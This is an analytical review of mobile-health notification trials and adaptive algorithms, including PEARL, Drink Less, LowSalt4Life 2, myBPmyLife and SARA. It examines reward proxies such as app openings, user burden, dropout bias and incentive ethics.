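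The comments help explain the worst score. Physical opportunity nudges often relied on pavements or stairs that some people did not have nearby. The fixed group's rule made this worse by sending more nudges on the themes where a person scored lowest in the survey, with each theme weighted by 5 minus its score. Someone with nowhere to walk might score 1 for physical opportunity and 4 for every other theme, giving weights of 4 for physical opportunity and 1 for each of the others. About 44% of this person's nudges, or 27 in 60 days, would then be about physical opportunity. Although the survey had correctly identified the obstacle, the nudges would repeatedly suggest things the person could not do.

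The learning algorithm did better here, sending 10% more ability nudges, the theme users rated highest, than the random group received. This came mainly from optimizing for steps, since ratings had little influence on the algorithm's predictions. At least for the choice of theme, a reward based on steps favored what users preferred.

Responses to the exit survey also favoured the algorithm, but few people answered. The journal article reports 2,985 responses, but its figures for the four groups add up to 2,151, or 27.9% of participants analysed. The lower total matches the one in the preprint, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025).

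| Group | Answered the survey | Would recommend nudges | Rated customization and relevance favourably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17.9% | 48.9% | 10.8% |
| Random | 30.5% | 74.0% | 26.7% |
| Fixed | 31.4% | 70.6% | 24.5% |
| Learning | 31.0% | 77.6% | 37.0% |

The learning group's ten-point lead over the random group on customization is probably not due to chance, but its lead of less than four points on recommending nudges could be. Almost half of the control group's respondents would also have recommended nudges, although they had received none, so some of the approval probably reflects goodwill towards the idea. The survey also took place in the final week, when people who had found the nudges unbearable had probably already left.

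### People missing from the analysis

To be included, a person had to record at least 500 steps on at least seven days in the month before the trial and in each month during it. This shows they were still wearing the tracker, but it also excludes anyone who gave up on the programme and the tracker together.

Suppose 100 people receive nudges. Eighty like them and walk 200 more steps a day. The other 20 find them so irritating that they walk 300 fewer steps a day and stop wearing the tracker. The true average gain is 100 steps a day, but an analysis of the 80 who remain would show a gain of 200 because the people harmed by the nudges are missing from the data.

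Nudges could also appear to work without changing how much anyone walks. If they drive away people who were about to become less active anyway, those who remain will look more active than the control group, which still includes such people.

In PEARL, 1,522 people withdrew, and Lee and colleagues excluded another 1,511 for recording too little data. Most of the remaining 2,719 were probably excluded because their records showed they had been too active to qualify. Removing them should not distort the comparison, because their earlier activity could not have depended on the group they later joined.

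Nudges did not appear to drive people away overall. The control group lost 447 people, or 13.5%, while the three groups that received nudges lost 1,075 between them, or 10.6%. But people in the control group had signed up for daily messages that never came, and some may have left for that reason, which could have hidden the effect of people leaving the other groups because the nudges annoyed them. Lee and colleagues do not give separate withdrawal figures for the three nudged groups, and the data are not public. A comparison with a group that received a nudge once or twice a week would have been more informative, because everyone in it would have received some nudges.

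People who withdrew or recorded too little data make up about 23% of everyone enrolled. If the same share of eligible people went missing from each group, and nudges had no effect on them, the 210-step advantage over the control group would shrink to about 163. The advantage would disappear completely only if nudges made the missing people walk about 720 fewer steps a day, which seems unlikely. The average result is therefore fairly robust to possible harm among the missing people, but it is little help in judging whether nudges served a minority badly.

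In another analysis, Lee and colleagues filled in the missing step counts statistically. Such methods generally assume that people who left resemble those with similar records who stayed. If irritation made people leave and the records don't reflect it, the filled-in counts won't account for it.

### Two or three minutes of walking

At an ordinary pace of about 100 steps a minute, 200 to 300 steps take two or three minutes. Lee and colleagues concede that this is modest for one person but argue that it could substantially benefit a large population, because other studies associate even small increases in daily steps with lower risks of heart disease and death. The journal version, unlike the preprint, says the extra steps must be "accompanied by vigorous activity" as well as sustained. PEARL did not measure vigorous activity, and it measured nothing after day 60.

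The argument from large numbers has some force, because a programme that costs almost nothing per person can do more good in total than an intensive one that reaches very few. For someone who chose to join, two minutes of walking may be well worth a message that takes seconds to dismiss.

But the interruptions also add up across the population. A million users would receive a million nudges a day, and 365 million a year if the benefit depends on continuing them. Adding up the benefit across all users while judging the burden one notification at a time makes the programme look better than it is.

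The average also doesn't show who benefits. A gain of 210 steps could mean that everyone walks 210 more, or that one person in ten walks 2,100 more and the other nine don't change. In the second case, nine out of ten nudges accomplish nothing, and an algorithm that learned to stop sending them would remove most of the burden without losing any of the benefit. Lee and colleagues say more work is needed on how the effect varies between people.

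The trial also did not test whether people need a nudge every day. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes a system in Singapore that sent 1.12 million nudges in 12 weeks. The commentary that overstated PEARL's result gives a figure of more than 84,000 participants, which would mean about 13 nudges each, or roughly one a week. Daily steps were 6.17% (179 steps) higher with nudges than without in one group of participants and 1.89% (73 steps) higher in another. The two trials differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the Singapore results suggest that much less frequent contact can produce gains of a similar order.

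They also show that a small average gain can come with many interruptions. People opened 13.1% of the nudges, about three times the usual rate for such messages, and left more than 970,000 unopened. *NudgeRank* treats the nudges as very well received because people rated 11.7% of those they opened "useful" and only 1.9% "not useful". The "useful" ratings amount to about 1.5% of all nudges sent.

Offering a daily nudge to people who ask for one is reasonable on this evidence, provided they can easily reduce the frequency. The case for turning it on by default for every Fitbit user is much weaker, because PEARL's participants had volunteered and the analysis covered only those who kept wearing the tracker. People who never asked for nudges would probably benefit less from them and find them more annoying.

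## Drink Less, LowSalt4Life 2 and myBPmyLife: does app use stand in for health?

PEARL's reward at least measured the behaviour the programme promoted. No sensor counts drinks or milligrams of salt, so designers of apps for drinking and diet often measure app opens instead, much as the MiWaves team rewarded completed check-ins. This assumes that a notification gets someone to open the app, that opening it changes what they do, and that the change improves their health. Trials of three apps, for alcohol, salt and blood pressure, have tested different steps in this sequence.

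### Drink Less: more openings, no clear gain in staying

Drink Less is a free British app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. Its most used feature is a drinks diary, and the standard version sends users the same reminder at 11 every morning to fill it in. In earlier usage data, half of users had stopped using the app within 22 days, and the team suspected that some of them had become habituated to the reminder.

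*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) compared three notification policies among 566 new users whose answers to a standard questionnaire indicated risky drinking. The 11 a.m. reminder was kept for 120 users, 97 got no notifications, and 349 entered a 30-day micro-randomised trial. In that trial, at 8 each evening, when people already used the app most, the app sent at random the standard reminder (probability 0.3), one of 30 new messages about how its tools could help (0.3), or nothing (0.4).

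| | Nothing sent | Standard reminder | New message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the app within an hour | 3.6% | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Opened the app within 24 hours | 28.0% | 34.2% | 35.1% |

After statistical adjustment, a notification made users 3.5 times as likely to open the app within the hour (95% interval 2.9 to 4.3). Sending 100 notifications produced about nine extra openings in the first hour but fewer than seven over 24 hours. About a quarter of the extra early openings therefore came from people who would have opened the app later anyway.

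Notifications had a much less certain effect on how long people kept using the app. Bell and colleagues counted someone as disengaged from the first of seven consecutive days without use. The median time to disengagement was 11 days in both the standard reminder and micro-randomised groups and 7 days without notifications, differences that chance could easily explain (p = 0.42). In the doctoral thesis *Designing Randomised Trials to Improve Engagement through Optimising the Notification Policy*, Bell (2023) concludes that the large immediate effect does not translate into a policy that keeps users engaged for longer.

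That conclusion is too firm. The team wanted 400 people in each of the two smaller groups and got about a quarter of that. By day 23, 69% of the standard group and 73% of the group without notifications had disengaged. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 16 points in favour of reminders to 8 points against them, so it includes the ten-point benefit the trial was designed to detect. The trial was also too small to show whether the effect on app openings faded. Its estimates are compatible with the effect halving over the month or growing by 40%.

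The trial offers little evidence about burden. The software did not record when people swiped a notification away, and the team disabled the app's own notification switch so that participants would receive their assigned policy. Anyone who wanted the messages to stop had to turn them off in the phone's general settings or leave the trial.

Bell and colleagues also could not tell whether notifications reduced drinking. Many diary entries were missing, and people often filled in several days at once, so the team judged the diaries too noisy to use. Other research on the app is mixed. *Predictors of Engagement, Response to Follow Up, and Extent of Alcohol Reduction* found no association between how much people used Drink Less and how much they cut down. *Effectiveness of a smartphone app (Drink Less) versus usual digital care* describes a later randomised trial that compared the app with a National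 Health Service advice page, with weekly drinking at six months as the main outcome. That trial's process evaluation, *Do engagement and behavioural mechanisms underpin the effectiveness of the Drink Less app*, found that self-monitoring and self-reported adherence explained part of the effect on drinking. But recording drinks is a more specific act than opening an app, and the people who do it faithfully may be the most determined to drink less.

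### LowSalt4Life 2: a reward within half an hour

LowSalt4Life 2 is a trial of an app that helps people with high blood pressure find food with less salt. Its decision points are arrivals at grocery stores and restaurants, which are detected from the phone's location. James, Krein and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient and Clinician Attitudes Toward Mobile Health Apps* that the trial had two groups of 200 people. Both groups had the app, but only one received notifications. For two months, people in that group had an 80% chance of a notification at each arrival. The team then randomised them again, so that about half stayed at 80% and a learning algorithm took over for the rest.

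Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, explain how they chose the reward. They wanted to know whether someone had picked a low-salt option. Asking after every visit would burden people, leave many gaps in the data and produce unreliable answers. Laboratory measures of sodium could not track individual decisions, and no passive sensor exists. They settled on a reward of 1 if the person opens the app within 30 minutes of arriving and 0 otherwise. Someone who opens the app in a restaurant may well be looking up the menu, so this reward is closer to the choice of food than opening the app at home would be. A shorter window would miss people who look later, and a longer one would count app use unrelated to the visit.

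The algorithm uses logistic regression to estimate how likely the person is to open the app with and without a notification, given factors including the time, the weather, whether they are shopping or socialising, and whether they have opened the app in the past week. Thompson sampling then sends a notification with a probability equal to the estimated probability that it makes opening the app more likely, up to a ceiling of 0.95. The probability of sending moves towards one half if past notifications seem to have made no difference, and falls below that if they seem to have made opening the app less likely.

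The algorithm therefore withholds notifications that seem to have no effect, but not those with a very small effect. Suppose the data leave no doubt that a notification raises the chance that a user opens the app from 68% to 70% at lunchtime and from 10% to 30% in the evening. The algorithm would send both notifications 95% of the time, although one extra app opening takes an average of 50 notifications at lunchtime and only five in the evening. A penalty for burden would let the algorithm treat the two cases differently. Gonzalez and colleagues did not include one, but suggest adding it in future work to account for habituation and burden.

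The team updated each person's policy only twice, after two months and after four, because people visit a store or restaurant just two to four times a week and the regression is expensive to run. By the first update, a participant has made 16 to 32 visits, only three to six of them without a notification. That is too few to show what one person does unprompted, so the model starts from the pattern across all participants and becomes more individual as data accumulate. If someone tires of the messages in week 9, the policy may not be updated to reflect this until week 16. Before then, it can adjust only through the record of whether they opened the app in the past week.

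Simulations helped the team decide how complex the regression should be. But the simulations could not test the choice of reward, because they modeled only the probability that a person would open the app, not what the person ate. In the more complex simulation, the effect of notifications shrank over time but stayed positive.

The trial's main results will not settle the question either, because the registry entry, University of Michigan's *lowsalt4life a mobile application to reduce sodium intake and blood pressure*, places the primary and secondary outcomes in the first two months, before the learning algorithm starts, and lists the other four months as exploratory. The main comparison can still show whether two months of notifications reduce sodium more than the app alone does. The earlier pilot by Dorsch and others, with 50 participants, found that sodium fell more with the app than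 without it, but could not separate the effect of the notifications from that of the rest of the app.

### myBPmyLife: twice the app use, no detectable change in behaviour

The myBPmyLife trial gave 602 people with high blood pressure a smartwatch and a blood pressure monitor. Half also received an app for setting goals and finding lower-salt food, with notifications about walking and diet. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, 2026) summarises the main results, published in 2025. At six months, the app group walked 489 more steps a day than the control group (95% interval 22 to 956) and consumed 285 mg less sodium (108 to 462). The programme did not lower systolic pressure, the higher of the two blood pressure readings, compared with self-monitoring alone.

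The gain in steps could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly a thousand a day. The sodium result is firmer, at about 9% of what participants ate at the start. Golbus repeats the blood pressure finding without an estimate or interval, so readers can't tell whether the programme had no effect or one too small for this trial to confirm. Participants' blood pressure was only mildly raised, which left less room for improvement. Similar programmes have done better on average. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of digital interventions targeting lifestyle factors* pooled 12 trials and found a reduction of 2.9 mmHg in systolic pressure (1.7 to 4.1).

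The team ran a micro-randomised trial of the notifications within the app group. Four times a day, the app had a 25% chance of sending a notification, split evenly between walking and diet. The analysis covers 287 people and 187,517 decision points.

| Notification | Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Steps in the next hour | +1% | −2% to +4% |
| Diet | Lower-salt choices recorded in the next 24 hours | −7% | −17% to +4% |
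| Diet | Any use of the app in the next hour | +96% | +81% to +110% |
| Diet | Searches for low-salt food in the next hour | +113% | +73% to +153% |

The interval for steps is narrow enough to rule out an average gain close to the 14% in the first HeartSteps trial, although HeartSteps measured steps over only half an hour and its participants were initially less active. In an exploratory analysis, walking notifications increased steps by about 4% among the less active half of myBPmyLife participants.

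The team decided to examine app use only after the trial, but the effects are too large to dismiss for that reason. Surprisingly, the notification doubled app use without increasing the number of food choices participants recorded in the app. More use might have been expected to produce more records even if nobody ate differently. People may have searched and then bought their usual food, or they may have chosen better food and not recorded it.

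The programme changed behaviour over six months, even though its notifications had no measurable effect within an hour or a day. Golbus suggests that the app's goals and feedback may have caused the change, or that the notifications may have worked more slowly, by teaching people about salt or reminding them of their goals. We cannot tell from the trial which explanation is right, because everyone in the app group received the notifications as well as the goals and feedback.

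### The untested link

| | Do notifications lead to openings? | Do notifications change behaviour? | Does the whole app change behaviour? | Does the whole app improve health? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink Less, 2023 trial | Yes, 3.5 times as likely within an hour | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| LowSalt4Life 2 | The algorithm learns this | Main comparison, over two months | Not tested, as both groups have the app | Not tested, as both groups have the app |
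| myBPmyLife | Yes, about twice as likely within an hour | No change detected within an hour or a day | Yes, more steps and less sodium | Systolic pressure not lowered |

None of the three trials directly tested whether opening the app changes behaviour, the link on which the LowSalt4Life 2 reward depends. Researchers can't easily assign people to open an app, but they can estimate the effect of an opening indirectly. If a notification influences behaviour only by getting people to open the app, then

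$$\text{effect of a prompted opening} = \frac{\text{change in behaviour per notification}}{\text{change in openings per notification}} .$$

For the diet notifications in myBPmyLife, the denominator of this fraction is clearly above zero, but the numerator is indistinguishable from zero. The best estimate is therefore that opening the app in response to a notification did not increase recorded lower-salt choices over the following day, though the interval includes a small benefit.

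This estimate applies only to openings that a notification causes, and people may use an app differently when they open it unprompted. In the Drink Less trial, the group without notifications had fewer but longer sessions, with a median of 43 seconds against 36 in the standard group. Bell and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention when they open the app unprompted. Frequent users can therefore be healthier than others even if an algorithm that uses notifications to maximise openings does little good.

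LowSalt4Life 2 may do better than myBPmyLife here because it sends notifications when people are about to choose food, rather than at four set times of day. But myBPmyLife shows that the reward could be high without any sign of better eating.

### Whom a reward for openings favours

Suppose Marta and Pavel both use a salt app. Marta likes browsing it. She opens it on 40% of visits with a notification and 10% of visits without one, but she still buys the same food. Pavel opens it on 12% of visits with a notification and 10% without. He usually reads the message on his locked screen, remembers that soup is salty and picks something else.

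After 24 visits, 19 of them with a notification, an algorithm using each person's data alone would be about 96% sure that notifications increase Marta's openings and only 55% sure for Pavel. It would notify her on 95% of visits, the maximum, and him on 55%. The notifications go mainly to the person who opens easily, although only Pavel's diet improves. (The real algorithm would soften the difference by pooling data across participants.)

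Rewarding app openings can also favour dependence. Over 60 shopping trips, one version of the app might teach people to read labels, so that they no longer need it after ten trips. Another might tell them what to buy each time, so that they open it on all 60. If both lead to the same shopping basket, the second version earns six times the reward, even though it leaves people less able to manage alone. A bandit would not learn to keep people dependent for the sake of future openings, because it ignores later effects, and it would send fewer notifications to someone who started opening the app unprompted. But an algorithm that planned ahead could learn to favour the second version, and designers who compare versions by usage could do the same, even without a commercial motive.

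Users may want to spend less time in an app. James and colleagues interviewed 28 people who had used the personalised LowSalt4Life app, and the interviewees named ease of use and a low time commitment as key considerations. An app that answers a question in one visit would suit them better than one that takes three, but it would score lower on a reward that counted every opening.

### Happy abandonment

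Counting app openings as a reward is most misleading in cases of happy abandonment, when people stop using an app because it has worked. Epstein, Caraway and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond Abandonment to Next Steps*, trace the idea to interviews with users of Wii Fit, an exercise game, who had moved on to other exercise and saw giving up the game as a success.

Epstein and colleagues surveyed 193 people who had stopped tracking their activity, spending or location. Of the 68 who had tracked activity, 46% stopped because it took too much effort, and 12% because they had learned enough. Most of that 12% said they still used what they had learned. One person who had tracked spending compared the software to training wheels that had served their purpose. But about 16% of the activity group quit because of the effort and felt guilty about it, and one man who had thought he could manage alone said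 his workouts had suffered since.

The 12% comes from online survey workers describing tracking tools, so it may not apply to an app that sends reminders about salt. If people who stop using an app after succeeding are a similar minority elsewhere, falling use will usually be a bad sign, and a reward for app openings will be roughly right on average. Its errors will still fall on the people the app has helped most. *Digital self-tracking, habits and the myth of discontinuance* (2024) adds that tracking continues to influence people after they put the device away, so an evaluation that ends with the last opening misses part of the effect, good or bad.

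Lee and Park (2025) discuss their study of standing alarms in *Understanding Disengagement in AI-based Just-in-Time Mobile Health Interventions*. They point out that people can obey an alarm without opening the app, so usage figures can underestimate engagement.

Gonzalez and colleagues expect that in the last months of LowSalt4Life 2, participants who have learned to choose low-salt food may stop opening the app, and that the algorithm may then send them fewer notifications than would be ideal. They accept this because sending fewer notifications also reduces habituation and burden. Fewer notifications are probably right for these participants, but the algorithm will treat people who have given up on the diet the same way, and they may need more help.

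Bell and colleagues propose nearly the opposite for Drink Less, which is to notify users when their pattern of use suggests they are about to disengage. This could bring back someone who has started drinking heavily again, but it would pester someone who has cut down and no longer needs the app. The app cannot distinguish these two users by a drop in how often they open it.

Designers could let users say when they no longer need reminders, for example by pressing a button, and then measure behaviour some months later in a sample of those who did, because people can be wrong about being ready to stop. For those who want to return, Epstein and colleagues suggest a programme for starting again instead of messages that point out a lapse. One of their interviewees was still ignoring emails from a budgeting app five years after giving it up.

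### Why designers still count openings

A bandit needs a reward after every decision, and app openings meet that need unusually well because they are free to record and require no effort from the user. In LowSalt4Life 2, the reward is always available within half an hour. Blood pressure after six months, by contrast, is affected by dozens of notifications as well as medication, stress and everything else in a person's life, so an algorithm could not use it to work out whether a particular message at the supermarket had helped.

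Health behaviour can also be hard to measure. In 2026, *The ManageHF Just-in-Time Adaptive Mobile App Interventions to Promote Self-Management* reported on a heart failure app that sent similar notifications in stores and restaurants. People with the notifications consumed 217 mg more sodium a day than the control group according to one food questionnaire, but 268 mg less according to a shorter screening questionnaire. Neither difference was statistically significant, and each comparison had only about 30 people. An algorithm that learned from measurements like these might do worse than one that learned from openings.

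Openings may also matter for new users, because people can't use a drinks diary or a food search without opening the app. This argument weakens as people learn, which is why Gonzalez and colleagues consider the reward suitable in the early months but less so near the end.

Statisticians are working on ways to judge notification policies directly by their lasting results. *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie, 2026) uses data from a finished micro-randomised trial to estimate which policy would have produced the best final outcome, such as substance use at six months. The usual approach gives more weight to participants whose notifications happened to match the policy under study, multiplying together one factor for each decision point. If the trial sent notifications with probability 0.5 and the policy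 would use 0.6, each match multiplies a person's weight by 1.2 and each mismatch by 0.8. After 60 decision points, the weight could in theory range from almost zero to about 56,000, so a few people could dominate the estimate. Wolf and colleagues make the estimate more stable by keeping the policy close to the trial's own probabilities at early decision points and letting it differ more later on.

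Their method can improve the next version of an app but cannot guide an algorithm during a trial, so designers will still need a reward they can measure quickly. Golbus recommends adding intermediate outcomes, such as steps over 24 hours or lower-salt choices over 48 hours. A team could reward its algorithm for app openings in the first weeks, use these outcomes to check whether the extra openings change anything, and stop rewarding openings if they don't.

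## SARA and simulated HeartSteps users: the burden of asking questions

It's hard to tell from app openings whether someone is tired, annoyed or losing interest. To find out, an app usually has to ask, and each question adds to the burden. People who are sick of questions are also the most likely to ignore them, but an unanswered question may only mean that someone was busy. The designers of the SARA app looked for ways to keep people answering. More recent algorithms are designed to determine when a question is worth asking.

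### Four random choices a day

The Substance Abuse Research Assistant (SARA) collected daily reports from young people who had recently binge drunk or used cannabis. It was a research tool rather than a treatment, so the distal outcome of its trial was the rate of self-reporting, according to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*. Between 6 p.m. and midnight each day, the app presented a short survey about mood, stress and loneliness. It also set two tasks: repeating a sequence of lit-up seashells and tapping two buttons for ten seconds. On Sundays, the app added 14 questions, including some about drinking and drug use.

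Rabbi, Philyaw Kotov and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Increasing Engagement in Substance Use Data Collection*, describe the 30-day micro-randomised trial. They recruited 73 people aged 14 to 24 in the emergency departments of a Michigan hospital. At each of four daily decision points, the software chose between two options with equal probability.

| Decision point | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
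| 4 p.m. | Song lyric or celebrity quote, or nothing | Report that evening |
| 6 p.m. | Plain reminder, or reminder with a persuasive line | Report that evening |
| After the survey | Meme or animated image, or nothing | Report the next day |
| After the tasks | Graph of the person's past week, or nothing | Report the next day |

Participants also earned fish for a virtual aquarium and small sums of money. The team did not randomise either incentive, so the trial cannot show how much they raised the response rate. Nor can it show how burdensome the survey was, because the team asked everyone to complete it every day.

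Nahum-Shani, Rabbi and colleagues (2021) found in *Translating Strategies for Promoting Engagement in Mobile Health* that participants reported on 62.3% of days, slightly below the rates in earlier studies that paid far more. The effect of the 4 p.m. message differed between weekdays and weekends, and the effect of the non-monetary incentives varied with their form. Nahum-Shani and colleagues consider the message ready for a larger trial but want to rethink the incentives first.

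### Fish that became trivial

The earlier design studies give more detail on how the incentives wore off. Rabbi, Philyaw-Kotov and colleagues (2020) explain in *Translating Behavioral Theory into Technological Interventions* that they based SARA on operant conditioning, the theory that the consequences of an action affect how often people repeat it. They drew 25 fish so that participants could unlock a new one almost every day, and left occasional days without one so that people would keep wanting more.

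In a pilot, 13 people completed the survey and tasks on 63.8% of the first ten days but only 34.6% of the last ten. Participants said the fish used as an incentive had become "trivial" and the reporting was repetitive. New fish might make the incentive more appealing, but the questions would be just as tedious.

The pilot paid 25 cents for three consecutive days of reports, rising to $3 for 30 days, and one missed evening broke the streak. A focus-group member had warned that losing a long streak would feel like punishment. Rabbi and colleagues then switched to $1 for every three-day streak, gave out more fish at the start, and had staff contact people who stopped reporting. In a 37-person field study of this version, the response rate fell from 71.7% in the first ten days to 64.4% in the next ten and 50.8% in the last ten.

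The new version did better than the pilot, but the team had changed several things at once and recruited different people, so it is unclear which change helped. Habituation had not gone away. Focus-group members who had only tried a demonstration rated the fish's likely influence at 2.45 out of 3, while people who had used the app for a month rated it at 1.7. (The published standard deviation for the second rating, 2.7, is impossible on a three-point scale, so the average may also contain an error.)

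Participants in the field study earned an average of $6.53, compared with $46.20 in a similar study with similar response rates. But they also received an average of 5.1 texts and calls from staff, so SARA may have saved money partly by bothering people more.

### Compensation or pressure

At SARA's response rate, a participant completed about 19 reports in a month, so $6.53 comes to roughly 35 cents a report. That seems modest pay for a few minutes' work, and most people would feel free to turn it down.

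The way SARA paid is harder to defend than the amount. Someone who reported on two evenings and skipped the third, all month, would complete 20 reports and earn nothing from streaks, while someone who reported on 20 consecutive evenings would earn $6. A tired participant who skipped the third evening of a streak would lose $1, including the pay for two reports already completed. A flat 35 cents a report would have cost about the same and paid for every report, though researchers have a reason to want unbroken records.

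Most of the payment in the trial did not depend on the daily reports. According to Rabbi and colleagues, participants received $20 for the first visit and a $30 gift card for the final interview. This is a good arrangement because someone who tires of the questions can stop answering and still receive most of the payment.

A payment becomes undue pressure when a person cannot comfortably refuse it, and that depends on the person as well as the sum. Rabbi and colleagues note that food and shelter would be powerful incentives but are ethically unacceptable in most research with people. The university students in their focus groups agreed that money was a huge pull at their age. A sum that barely matters to an employed adult could persuade a 15-year-old to keep answering questions about drug use that they would rather skip. Money can also "backfire", as Nahum-Shani and colleagues put it, by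 weakening people's own motivation.

Non-monetary incentives can also put pressure on people. SARA delivered memes at random because unpredictable rewards can sustain a behaviour even when there are fewer of them. Slot machines work on the same principle, so random rewards were an awkward choice for young people recruited because of risky substance use, even if a meme does little harm. One persuasive reminder told participants that reporting took only a minute, which was probably untrue on Sundays.

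The follow-up contact is the most questionable part. Two days of silence led to a text, three more days to another, and seven days to a phone call. Staff stopped only after three weeks without a reply or a report. Checking that the app still works is reasonable, but after that, staff could treat continued silence as a sign that the person wants to be left alone.

### Choosing whether to ask

Adaptive treatments are likely to need such reports too. *Developing an Adaptive Mobile Intervention to Address Risky Substance Use*, which describes SARA's successor, calls daily assessments critical for tailoring support. Instead of trying to persuade people to answer every day, a system could ask only when the answer would be useful.

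*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (October 2025) presents an algorithm that chooses when to survey a user. In the paper's version of HeartSteps, the algorithm makes two decisions each day: whether to send Marta a survey about her commitment to being active, and then whether to send a walking suggestion. Her commitment is also the reward. If the algorithm sends the survey, it learns her commitment exactly. Otherwise it estimates it from her steps and how often she is active without prompting.

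Let $b$ be the algorithm's current estimate of her commitment $u$, expressed as a probability for each possible level. Let $V_1$ and $V_0$ be the best long-run reward it can expect with and without a survey today. The value of asking is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b[V_1(u)] - \mathbb{E}_b[V_0(u)]}_{\text{delayed effect of the survey}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b[V_0(u)] - V_0(b)}_{\text{benefit of knowing}} .$$

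The benefit of having more information is never negative, because the app can always act as it would have without it, but the delayed effect of asking questions is negative if surveys wear people out.

Suppose Marta's commitment is equally likely to be high or low. A suggestion gains 4 points if her commitment is high and loses 2 if it is low, while silence gains nothing. Without a survey, the best choice is to send the suggestion, for an average gain of 1. With a survey, the app sends it only when her commitment is high, for an average gain of 2. The survey answer is therefore worth 1 point, and the app should ask if the survey does less than 1 point of later harm. If a suggestion would help at either level, the answer would not change today's decision, so it would be worth nothing.

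The algorithm learns the later harm instead of relying on designers to set a penalty for burden. Its state includes Marta's engagement, which surveys and suggestions can reduce. It estimates the long-run value of each choice, counting tomorrow's reward at 90% of today's. If surveys tend to leave her less engaged, the estimated value of asking falls. Like Thompson sampling, it explores by drawing plausible estimates at random and acting on them.

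The surveys may never stop, because Marta's commitment keeps changing. Even an algorithm with a perfect model of her behavior may still need to check her current commitment. An algorithm could eventually stop surveying her if it needed the surveys only to estimate the average result of an action.

The paper also proves that, with the option to measure, the data needed to learn about hidden states grow only polynomially with the length of the problem, whereas in general they can grow exponentially. The proof covers problems with a finite number of states and a reward that is visible without asking, so it does not apply to HeartSteps, where the reward is the hidden commitment itself.

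### Forty-two simulated users

The researchers tested the algorithm on 42 simulated users, each based on a HeartSteps participant. They compared it with one algorithm that sent a survey every day and another that never did. They varied how much a survey harmed later commitment. They also varied how much the effect of a suggestion depended on current commitment, which determines how useful a survey is. The table shows which algorithm collected the most reward. Effect sizes are in standard deviations.

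| Later harm of a survey | Survey of little use (0.026) | Moderate use (0.119) | Most use (0.191) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always ask | Always ask | Always ask |
| 0.010 | Never ask | Choose when to ask | Choose when to ask |
| 0.039 | Never ask | Never ask | Never ask |

(The paper's discussion swaps the names of the two harmful settings. The table follows the labels on its charts.)

The algorithm that chose when to survey users performed best in only two of the nine settings, both with slightly harmful surveys and useful answers. When surveys did no harm, it came a close second because it had to learn that asking was safe. When surveys did more harm, it fell behind at first because it had to survey people to learn that surveys harmed them, but it later gained reward faster than the algorithm that never asked. Capping surveys in the early weeks would limit this harm to users.

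The results also suggest that a few surveys can be enough. The algorithm that asked only occasionally learned how commitment changes almost as accurately as the one that asked every day. In a further test, where unprompted activity was uninformative about commitment, the algorithm that never asked did much worse. Asking is therefore most useful for states that sensors measure poorly, such as mood or cravings.

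The researchers set the harm of surveys by hand because the HeartSteps data they used included no decisions about whether to send a survey. As with the Oralytics simulations, the tests show what follows from an assumption about burden but can't establish whether that assumption is true. The researchers also assumed that greater engagement always increases commitment.

The simulated users answered every survey, which is even less realistic. If Marta replied only 62% of the time, as SARA's participants did, the information from a survey would be worth 0.62 points on average instead of 1. A survey that lost 0.8 points later would then not be worth sending, if it bothered her even when she didn't reply. Her silence might also mean she was irritated, which the model can't represent.

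### When following advice changes the next response

Whether Marta follows a suggestion can also affect how she responds to later ones. A walk might leave her pleased with herself or worn out, while a suggestion she ignores may only annoy her. A burden penalty based on the number of prompts, such as the one in Oralytics, is the same in both cases, and so is the dosage measure in HeartSteps.

Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, published in May, separate the two effects. For a single type of recommendation, their model is

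$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,u_t + c\,d_t + w_t, \qquad P(d_t = 1 \mid u_t = 1) = \sigma(x_t + \mu).$$

Here $x_t$ is the person's capacity to engage, and $a$ is the share of it that carries over to the next day. The variable $u_t$ is 1 if the app makes a recommendation, $d_t$ is 1 if the person follows it, and $w_t$ is noise. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ turns capacity into a probability of following the recommendation, and $\mu$ adjusts for how easy the recommendation is to follow. The effect of receiving a recommendation is $b$, and the additional effect of following it is $c$.

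Suppose $b = -0.5$ and $c = 0.8$. If Marta follows 75% of recommendations, each one changes her capacity by an average of −0.5 + 0.75 × 0.8 = +0.1. If she is tired and follows only 25%, the average change is −0.3, and this loss makes her less likely to follow the next one. A fixed burden penalty would be too high when she follows most recommendations and could be too low when she is tired. An algorithm with this model can plan to send her nothing or suggest something easier until she recovers.

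Pulick and colleagues' algorithm, UCB-BOLD, uses optimistic estimates for recommendations whose effects are uncertain, so it tries them until it has enough evidence to rule them out. They prove that its total shortfall from the best possible policy grows roughly with the square root of time. The average daily shortfall therefore shrinks towards zero, provided people behave as the model assumes.

Pulick and colleagues based their simulations on data from 16 office workers who each hour randomly received a prompt to stand up, a prompt to move, or no prompt. The fitted model suggested that prompts reduced capacity, especially prompts to move, while following them restored some of it. The researchers generated 100 synthetic patients from these estimates, which were quite uncertain, and simulated two years of daily recommendations.

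They scored each algorithm so that the best policy had a shortfall of 0 and random recommendations had a shortfall of about 1. Among the worst-served 5% of patients, UCB-BOLD had a typical shortfall of 0.30, compared with 0.66 for the next best algorithm. Among the worst-served half, the figures were 0.13 and 0.37. Simpler policies worked well for many patients, up to half in some settings, so planning mainly helped those whom a simple rule would have served badly.

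The comparison favoured UCB-BOLD because the synthetic patients followed the same equations that the algorithm assumed. The simulations also treated hour-to-hour changes as day-to-day changes, although people may recover from an annoying prompt much faster than from an exhausting week. They included an imaginary "motivating" recommendation, absent from the office study, that imposed no burden when made and, in most settings, raised capacity when patients followed it.

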